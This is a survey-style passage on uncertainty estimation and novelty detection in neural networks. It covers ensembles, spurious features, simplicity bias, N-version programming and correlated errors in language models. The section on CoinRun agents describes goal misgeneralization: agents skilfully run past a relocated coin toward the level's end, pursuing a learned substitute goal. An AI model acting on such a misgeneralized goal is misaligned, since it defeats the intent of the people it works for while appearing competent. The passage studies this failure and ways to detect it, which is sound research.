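Linear extrapolation is correct when the target function is linear, and Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network then converges to the target everywhere, provided the training data cover every direction. When they held one input dimension constant in training, errors outside the training data were much larger, even though the target was still linear. A simulator with a single friction value would create this situation for any network that takes friction as an input.

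*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant, rather than continuing in a straight line, as inputs move away from the training data. The constant is usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. Rocha and colleagues accept this result and limit their own claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and without the normalisation layers that keep internal values within a range. The drift helps classifiers, because their best blind guess is usually unconfident, and this may partly explain why softmax confidence worked as a detector for Hendrycks and Gimpel. The drift may harm an ensemble that predicts distances. Under squared error, the best blind guess is the training average, which is the same for every member, so the members could all drift to it and agree.

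### Scores that stop responding to distance

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis of Hein and colleagues from single classifiers to groups of them. Its theorem covers ensembles and variational methods, which learn an approximate distribution over a network's weights and sample several networks from it. As one feature of the input grows without limit, four common uncertainty scores each converge to a fixed value: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across members, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters, the part of that entropy due to disagreement among members.

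The proof applies the earlier argument to each member. As the input moves outward, it eventually enters an outer region of each network where that network's softmax output levels off, so the average levels off too. The resulting uncertainty score can be high or low. If five members all predict the same label with near certainty, they barely disagree. If three predict one label and two predict another, the averaged probabilities stay near 0.6 and 0.4. Beyond a certain distance, the score depends on how the members happened to split and no longer increases as the input moves further away.

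The theorem holds only if the input moves along one coordinate axis and the matrix $V$ contains no zeros in each member's outer region, so that the moving feature affects every label's score. A decision boundary parallel to the axis breaks the second condition. In a two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a $V$ with a zero in it. Ulmer and Cinà also found that an ensemble trained to have diverse members showed fewer large areas of constant uncertainty, and that mutual information tended to be lowest around the training data. A fixed level of uncertainty can therefore still be a useful warning if it happens to be high, but the theorem means that a high level is not guaranteed.

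These limit theorems don't cover novel inputs that aren't extreme, but networks can agree on those too. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained 20 networks on a noisy sine wave, with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely between 0 and 1, although they had no training data there either.

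Madras and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of *underdetermination*, meaning that models in the same class can fit the training data equally well but make many different predictions. They estimate this disagreement from a single trained network by nudging its parameters in directions that barely affect the training loss and measuring how much the prediction changes. On the sine wave, the method separated inputs outside the training ranges from those inside with an AUROC above 0.9. Disagreement is a reasonable measure of underdetermination, which is a real source of error. But if every model in the class makes the same wrong prediction, the prediction is not underdetermined, and the method will not detect the error.

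### What the variance of very wide models measures

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) shows that disagreement among ensemble members does not have its usual meaning when models have more parameters than training examples. Researchers usually treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty because, with enough data, all members would converge on one answer, so a spread suggests that data are missing. The paper studies regression on random features, in which each model draws $D$ features at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights that combine them. When $D$ is larger than the number of examples $N$, every model can fit the data perfectly. All members see the same data and differ only in their random features.

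Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction, at every input, as one model of infinite width. Write $h_D$ for a model with $D$ features and $h_\infty$ for the infinitely wide one. Since $h_\infty$ is also the members' average, the variance between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h_D(x)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The ensemble's variance measures how far a prediction is expected to move if the model is made wider. If the infinitely wide model extrapolates wrongly, the ensemble members' predictions cluster around its wrong answer, and they cluster more tightly as the members get wider.

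Classical measures of uncertainty concern something else. A frequentist asks how the prediction would vary if the training sample had been different, and a Bayesian asks how much the functions that remain plausible after seeing the data differ at $x$. Dern and colleagues find that ensemble variance matches the Bayesian quantity in a special case, when the features behave like independent Gaussian variables. Then

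$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h_D(x)\big)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty that a *Gaussian process*, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions, would report at $x$. The norm $\|h_\infty\|$ measures the complexity of the fitted function and doesn't depend on $x$. With six training examples, an increase from 200 to 2,000 features divides the variance by about ten, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. A detector could survive this if its designers reset the threshold, because the ranking of inputs stays the same. With ReLU features even the ranking is unreliable, and Dern and colleagues measured large differences between ensemble variance and Gaussian-process uncertainty across the range of inputs.

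These theorems apply to models with fixed features and little or no regularisation, whereas real networks learn their features. But Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of ordinary networks predicted house prices about as accurately as single networks with the same total number of parameters. This supports the comparison for accuracy, but is only indirect evidence about detecting novelty.

### Two targets from 2026

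Rocha and colleagues measured how closely an ensemble's disagreement follows its error when the true function is known. In one experiment the target was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. At radii outside the training range, an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, and its members' disagreement was 9% as large. They attribute this to the members all extending straight lines in the same direction.

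A second ensemble received only $r$ as its input, and this built-in symmetry meant that a change of angle could not affect it. At new angles its error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar data, and its disagreement was 1.85 times the error. At new radii the error rose to 4.88, worse than that of the ordinary ensemble, and the disagreement was again unreliable.

At a ratio of 0.09, disagreement greatly understated the error, but it might still have triggered an alarm. An error of 2.42 at that ratio implies a disagreement of about 0.22, which could exceed a threshold set on familiar inputs. The size of the disagreement would be a poor guide to how much harm the error could do.

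The other target was the periodic function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter circle at radii between 1 and 2.2, and the test points lay at radii from 2.2 to 4. Because the function repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$, anyone who knows the period can work out some distant values from the training data. At radius 3 the sum is 9, and subtracting $2\pi$ gives 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. This doesn't work at radius 2.5, even though it is closer to the training data, because the sum is 6.25 and subtracting $2\pi$ gives −0.03, which is outside that range.

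In this sense, 56.3% of the test points were answerable. They were on average farther from the training data than the unanswerable points (1.16 against 0.82), and six ReLU networks disagreed more on them (0.78 against 0.57). Distance and disagreement therefore detected unanswerable points worse than guessing would, with AUROCs of about 0.31 and 0.33. A program that searched combinations of standard mathematical operations recovered the exact formula and answered the answerable points with an error of about $10^{-16}$.

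Rocha and colleagues conclude that such detectors rank the points backwards. That is true if a detector is meant to identify the points that a learner with the right formula could answer from the data. But the networks had not found the formula, and their error was 4.43 on the answerable points and 4.21 on the others, so an alarm on an answerable point was a correct warning about the networks' own predictions. The experiment shows that distance from the data is different from answerability, but not that distance is a bad guide to where these networks fail.

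### Does reliable extrapolation require an exact model?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much broader claim from these results and a survey of other systems. They argue that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. They add that only a model that implements a hypothesis about that structure can identify which questions its data leave open.

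Their best evidence compares two simple functions. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ extrapolates almost perfectly, because $|x|$ is straight on each side of zero and the network also continues in a straight line on each side of the data. The same kind of network trained on $x^2$ fails just outside the data. If too little data or poor optimisation caused the failure, it should affect both functions. Extrapolating well also requires training data that covers every bend in the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of them will not produce the other forty-seven.

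Rocha and colleagues say that the claim is not a theorem, but their conditions for refuting it are demanding. A network that uses a fitted approximation would have to match a curved target exactly under shifts chosen by an adversary. High accuracy on a realistic shift would not count, so most of the evidence that engineers could collect could not refute the claim. The conditions also leave open how far an approximation can extrapolate before its errors matter. A robot can usually tolerate a millimetre of error, and in the parabola experiment the GELU network tracked the curve fairly closely for some distance outside the data.

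The program that found the formula also relied on a choice made in advance, since its list of operations included the sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the program returned a wrong formula. This failure was detectable because the squared error on the training data rose from about $10^{-32}$ to 0.02. The failure of a network with sine-shaped units was not similarly detectable from its training error. The network fitted the training data one to two orders of magnitude better than a ReLU network, but its error at new radii still exceeded 1 on a function whose values stay between −1 and 1.

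Learning a rule exactly does not prevent confident errors when the rule changes. A robot that had recovered the exact equation of motion for its training floor would correctly predict the effect of every push on that floor, including pushes far outside its data. On the slippery floor, its predictions would be wrong but just as confident.

### Building in ignorance

Hein and colleagues show that overconfidence far from the data can be avoided. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to inputs near one training example and fades with distance, so the predicted probabilities become nearly equal far away. For ReLU networks, they propose adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident predictions on them, including on the most confidently classified variants that an optimiser can find nearby. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets,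 but the method depends on the designers' choice of noise to represent novel inputs.

A Bayesian approach replaces the single set of weights with a distribution over weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig analyse classifiers with two labels and a Gaussian distribution over the weights. If the network's output has mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$, the confidence is approximately

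$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m(x)|}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Far from the data, the mean grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so the confidence approaches a limit below 1. With a mean of $2\alpha$ and a variance of $4\alpha^2$, the limit is 83%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that treating only the last layer in this way is enough to produce such a limit.

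The limit depends on how widely the weights may vary, which depends partly on the *prior*, the distribution that the designers assign to the weights before training. In the example, a variance of $16\alpha^2$ would give a limit of 69%, and a variance of $0.25\alpha^2$ would give 99.8%. A wider prior always lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues show that it also lowers confidence near the data, so designers cannot make it as wide as possible.

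*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three authors, strengthens the result by adding a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and all labels become equally likely in the limit, while the network's average output stays the same. The cubic growth comes from the *kernel*, the function that specifies how strongly a Gaussian process's values at two inputs are related. The added uncertainty would therefore rise at the same rate whether the network's straight-line extrapolation was right, as for $|x|$, or wrong, as for $x^2$.

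Other methods make uncertainty depend directly on distance from the training examples. With a common kernel and a single noise-free example, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process at distance $d$ from the example is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. It is zero at the example and approaches its prior value of 1 far away. The *length scale* $\ell$ determines what counts as far. At a distance of 1, the uncertainty is 0.63 if $\ell=1$ and 0.04 if $\ell=5$. Designers can fit $\ell$ to the training data, but that fit reflects only how quickly the function varied where it was observed.

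Raw pixels are a poor space for measuring distance, so Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, applied the Gaussian process to a network's learned features. They argue that high-quality uncertainty estimates require awareness of distance from the training data, and their single network was competitive with deep ensembles on image and language tasks. A longer account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), specifies that the uncertainty grows with the straight-line distance between features.

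This works only if novel inputs remain far from familiar ones after the network has processed them. In *feature collapse*, the network discards differences that its task doesn't require, and very different inputs end up with nearly the same features. This would explain the dogs that Li and colleagues found among the cats. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) counters it by limiting how much the features $h$ may shrink or stretch distances:

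$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth enough to generalise. The resulting method beat other single-network methods at distinguishing house numbers from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

The lower bound preserves whichever input distance the designers choose. If they compare pixels, dimming the lights over the table puts every frame far from its brighter version, and the features must keep much of that difference even though the block behaves as before.

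## Confidence that rests on spurious or incomplete features

Few networks preserve distances between inputs in this way. An ordinary network can give a confident answer for a novel input that has one of the features that separated the training examples, however much else has changed. Some of these features are *spurious*, meaning they predict the right answer in training but not in the new situation. For example, photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a network that relies on water can confidently mistake a boat for a waterbird.

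### When the background outweighs the bird

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, analyse this mechanism with Gaussian features. Let $y=1$ for waterbirds and $y=-1$ for landbirds. One feature, $b$, describes the bird, and another, $w$, describes the background:

$$b\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_b,\,s_b^2),\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_w,\,s_w^2).$$

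If the classes are equally common and the two features vary independently within each class, the best classifier's confidence in "waterbird" is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2\mu_b}{s_b^2}\,b+\frac{2\mu_w}{s_w^2}\,w\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Suppose that both means are 1, and that the standard deviation is 1 for the bird and 0.5 for the background. The background varies less within each class, so it gets a weight of 8 and the bird a weight of 2.

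| Picture | $b$ | $w$ | $2b+8w$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 1 | 1 | 10 | Waterbird, 99.995% |
| Boat on water | 0 | 1 | 8 | Waterbird, 99.97% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −6 | Landbird, 99.8% |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided, 50% |

The boat has no bird features, yet the classifier's confidence hardly drops. An alarm triggered by low confidence would catch the indoor cat but miss the boat and the stranded waterbird. A classifier that used only the bird would be undecided about the boat, but engineers would have no reason to choose it based on the training data, because it is right on 84.1% of familiar pictures, compared with 98.7% for the classifier that uses both features.

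Ming and colleagues prove that a strong enough background can produce any confidence short of certainty. Data from several environments may not prevent this. Suppose water looks blue at one site and rippled at another. The sum of blueness and rippling can then be equally predictive at both sites, so a method that keeps only features that are predictive in every environment would keep that sum. They prove that such a combination exists whenever there are no more environments than background features and the environments' average backgrounds are linearly independent.

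### Varying the correlation

To measure the effect on detection, Ming and colleagues trained image classifiers on bird pictures with a controlled correlation $r$, the share of waterbirds that appear over water and of landbirds that appear over land. At $r=0.5$ the background says nothing about the label. They then tested a confidence score on landscapes with no bird in them and on unrelated photographs of house numbers. With thresholds that allow 5% false alarms, the detector missed these shares of the novel images:

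| Correlation $r$ | Landscapes without birds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 43.9% |

The trend is rough. Each figure averages four runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for the landscapes, and almost all of the increase for landscapes comes between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. The detector also missed most landscapes when the background was useless for the task, so the correlation explains only part of the difficulty. But the classifiers' answers fit the mechanism well. They labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In a second task, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training portraits were men, hair-colour classifiers labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

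Measuring distance between features helped much more with unrelated images than with landscapes. At $r=0.7$, the Mahalanobis detector missed 0.8% of unrelated images, while softmax confidence missed 47.5%. On landscapes, they missed 69.4% and 74.7%, respectively. Engineers who tested only with unrelated images would conclude that feature distance had nearly solved the problem.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same pattern, with softmax confidence sometimes ranking such images at or below chance. They weight each training example by $p(y)/p(y\mid z)$, where $z$ is the background, so that the background no longer predicts the label. At a correlation of 0.9 with equally common classes, a waterbird over water gets a weight of 0.56 and a waterbird over land a weight of 5. At a correlation of 0.7, the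 weighting raised the AUROC on bird pictures from 0.82 to 0.87, while five methods designed to generalise across environments scored between 0.81 and 0.83.

The designers must know in advance which feature is spurious, although Zhang and Ranganath did about as well by treating the outer border of each picture as the background. The training data must also contain exceptions. If every waterbird appears over water, there are no exceptions to give extra weight to. A simulator with constant friction has the same problem. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector for cases where the spurious feature is unknown, and reports better results than earlier methods.

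### Why new random seeds select the same feature

The best classifier in the bird example used both features, but real networks may use only one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four.

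They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predict the label perfectly, trained networks on them, and then shuffled features between examples. The networks' performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but barely changed when all the complex ones were, even when there were 249 of them. In another test, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Networks even relied more on a simple feature that was 95% accurate than on complex ones that were 100% accurate.

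If the complex features contradict the simple one, the network stays confident because the contradiction doesn't affect its output. Shah and colleagues point out that detectors based on the network's scores may then fail as well.

Retraining with new random weights doesn't help much, because the bias toward simple features comes from the data and the training method. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the starting weights, training moves the weights on the simple feature close to a fixed size and leaves those on the complex feature near their small random starting values. Nearly every seed therefore produces a network that relies on the same feature. Their ensembles of independently trained networks used none of the complex features, and neither did networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. Some methods try to make ensemble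 members less alike by training them to disagree.

These datasets deliberately exaggerate the contrast between simple and complex features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition and proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Medical images provide more realistic evidence. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using either infrared images or ordinary photographs of the same tissue after staining. Accuracy was 76.4% with infrared images and 83.9% with stained ones. When the researchers first converted the infrared images into imitation stained images, accuracy was 83.2%, so the infrared images did contain the necessary information.

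The infrared networks had learned little about the shape of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum and retrained, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for stained images. The spectrum is a real sign of cancer, so this feature was incomplete rather than spurious, but the networks' confidence was still less reliable. When Oh and colleagues rejected the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the remaining infrared predictions were worse calibrated with all eleven estimators they tried. They think this is probably because difficult cases differ in subtle tissue structure, which the features barely capture. The best general-purpose remedy recovered 4.0 of the missing 7.5 points. Of several methods that also used the imitation stained images, only one recovered all 7.5.

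### A classifier's question and a detector's question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures follow from how the detectors work. A classifier learns to choose among known labels, and neither its softmax confidence nor its feature distances estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. The classifier that placed dogs among cats was 95% accurate on the three classes it was trained on, so its features were adequate for that task.

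To find out how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They fitted a linear classifier to separate features of familiar images from features of novel ones. This classifier is an oracle, because it learns from novel images, which a real detector never sees in advance. It still could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some inputs that a linear one cannot.

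Useful features can also be hard to find among the others. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best exposed the novel images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one novel set made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose the right directions without knowing what kind of novel images will appear.

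Uncertainty about labels also causes false alarms. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the network uncertain about the label even though the photographs resemble its training data. Uncertainty-based scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested three common remedies:

- **Epistemic uncertainty.** They put a Bayesian final layer on fixed features and increased the amount of familiar training data. Detection got worse, approaching that of a single ordinary network, as their argument about ensembles predicts.
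- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains a network to be undecided on a collection of outlier images. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, and it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.
- **An extra class for unknown objects.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more closely.

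They conclude that using classifiers in this way is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments do show that a detector can fail no matter how accurate the classifier is. But how often it fails depends on which features the network has, and a three-class network is an extreme case.

### Agents that head for the wrong place

Features also determine what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities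 but acts as if it had a different goal.

The agent's training did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right". In a maze experiment, agents trained to find a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises the condition as one in which levels that separate the true goal from its substitute are rare in training and common in deployment.

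A few exceptions in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often if 2% of training levels placed it at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in a repeat of the experiment, scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But engineers must know that the coin's position matters before they can vary it, so these fixes don't help with a change that nobody anticipated.

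An agent that detected the misplaced coin could ask for help instead. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their CoinRun agent handed control to an expert, trained with randomly placed coins, whenever its uncertainty about the next action passed a threshold set on training levels. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and all five did better than never asking. However, the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and asking at random moments worked significantly better.

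Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent had realised there was no coin at the wall. A simpler explanation is that staying at the wall was itself unfamiliar, because training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside it.

They also tried an anomaly detector on the observations, using either the raw image or the agent's own features. The version with the agent's features did about as well as asking at random, but its requests were unrelated to the coin. To see what was achievable, they trained helpers directly on the test levels, which a real system could not do. A helper given the raw image asked for the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

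Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a helper might fail to use information that the features contain. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test. Both helpers did far better than asking at random, so even if the features omit the coin, they contain useful information about where an expert would help.

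A larger study suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the test conditions. To choose a rule without that access, they simulated the agent's future weakness by training a weaker agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as the expert. They then kept the rule that worked best for this pair. The method was effective, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will perform after the change.

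### What broad pretraining supplies

A network trained on a wide range of images may already have the features that training on a narrow task would leave out. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six large pretrained vision models as detectors, without adapting them to the task. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, did best by a large margin when the score was distance to the nearest training examples. Fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet made detection worse on three of four novel datasets, which is consistent with the idea that training on labels discards features the labels don't require.

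*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the newer DINOv3 models. With the largest model, a label-free Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC close to 1 on many of the easier benchmarks, and 0.865 and 0.908 on two harder sets of novel images. On the dataset used for the harder tests, the average gap between this detector and a competing one shrank from 0.093 with the smallest model to 0.005 with the largest, so good features seem to matter more than the choice of detector.

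Increasing model size has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of increasing size on a set of novel images chosen to resemble ImageNet. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, their oracle's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size. Most of the gap between the detector and the oracle disappeared when they used the novel images to choose the relevant directions.

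For the block-pushing robot, a broadly pretrained network could well detect a warped table that the simulator never included. It would also detect new lighting, and distance alone does not show which of the two will affect how the block moves.

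## Whether separately trained models err together, and attempts to make them differ

When a bird classifier that relies on the background misclassifies a boat, its output doesn't reveal the error, but a second classifier that relies on the features of birds would give a different answer. A second model therefore helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Software engineers faced this problem long before deep ensembles existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an example from the Airbus A310. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, much as a two-member ensemble can raise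 an alarm when its members disagree.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The case for N-version programming rests on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, both should then fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test this assumption.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 results in the process. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those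 of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 (including those six) succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of cases, which is more often than any of them did, the chance of eight or more failing together on at least one of a million cases would be about 1 in 5,000.

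Most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, so professional teams might do better. But Knight and Leveson suspected that the programs shared errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts were most difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its findings.

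The method was also expensive, since each version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again.

### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose version would fail on input $x$. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two authors at random. On a given input, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

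$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two models erred independently, the probability that both err would be the square of the mean difficulty. The variance of difficulty adds to this probability and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure and that 30% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.3%, but joint failures are a hundred times more common than independence predicts:

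| | If failures were independent | With this variation in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs both fail | 0.0009% | 0.09% |
| At least two of three programs fail | 0.0027% | 0.216% |
| Share of one program's failures that another also has | 0.3% | 30% |

The last row matters most for a detector. If programs that fail on the same input also give the same wrong output, an alarm based on disagreement misses 30% of failures instead of 0.3%. Adding programs can also make a majority vote less accurate. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a vote among three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more programs vote.

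These are averages over the whole population of authors, so a particular pair of programs could do better. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* makes the same qualification.

For the block-pushing robot, the population is all the networks that the training procedure might have produced. Nearly all of them fail on a push on the slippery floor, so $\theta$ is close to 1 for that input. Tests in the simulator wouldn't reveal this, because they measure the variance of $\theta$ only over inputs that the simulator generates.

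Training with a new random seed draws another network from the same population. If the two models instead come from different populations, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the same derivation gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance can be negative when the inputs that are hard for one kind of model are easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independent models would. The practical question is how much changing the architecture, data or developer lowers the covariance.

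### Error consistency in image classifiers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often two classifiers are right or wrong on the same images. Independent classifiers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ would both be right or both be wrong on a share $c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$ of images. If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their *error consistency* is

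$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two classifiers with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If this happens on 90% of images, $\kappa$ is 0.69, and both are wrong on 15% of images instead of 4%. For models of equal accuracy, $\kappa$ is the excess in joint failures (here 11 percentage points) divided by the largest possible excess (16 points).

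Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet with ten people. The test images were line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than the people were. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the pictures with conflicting textures, a standard network and a recurrent one modelled on the brain had a consistency of 0.711. The average was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between the standard network and people. A person would therefore have given a much more independent second opinion than another network.

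An alarm based on disagreement can still work when $\kappa$ is high, because two networks can both be wrong and give different labels. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the diversity of their predictions. Diversity was higher on unfamiliar images, as earlier work had found, but it was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar images with equal average uncertainty. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

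The ensemble members therefore disagreed more on unfamiliar images mainly because each was less certain about them. An alarm based on that disagreement would largely flag the same images as one based on a single network's confidence. Abe and colleagues found the same for ensembles of mixed architectures. They also found that replacing a single small network with either an ensemble of four networks or one larger network improved predictions on much the same images. This fits Dern and colleagues' theorem that an ensemble's variance measures the effect of making the model wider.

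The unfamiliar images were only fairly mild departures from the familiar ones, either new photographs of the same classes or familiar photographs with effects such as blur and fog. Diversity might still add more under other kinds of change.

### Language models from different companies

Language models seem likely to vary more, since rival companies train them on different data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Comparing the two models can't detect these shared errors.

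On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models gave the same answer on an average of 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more answer choices, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

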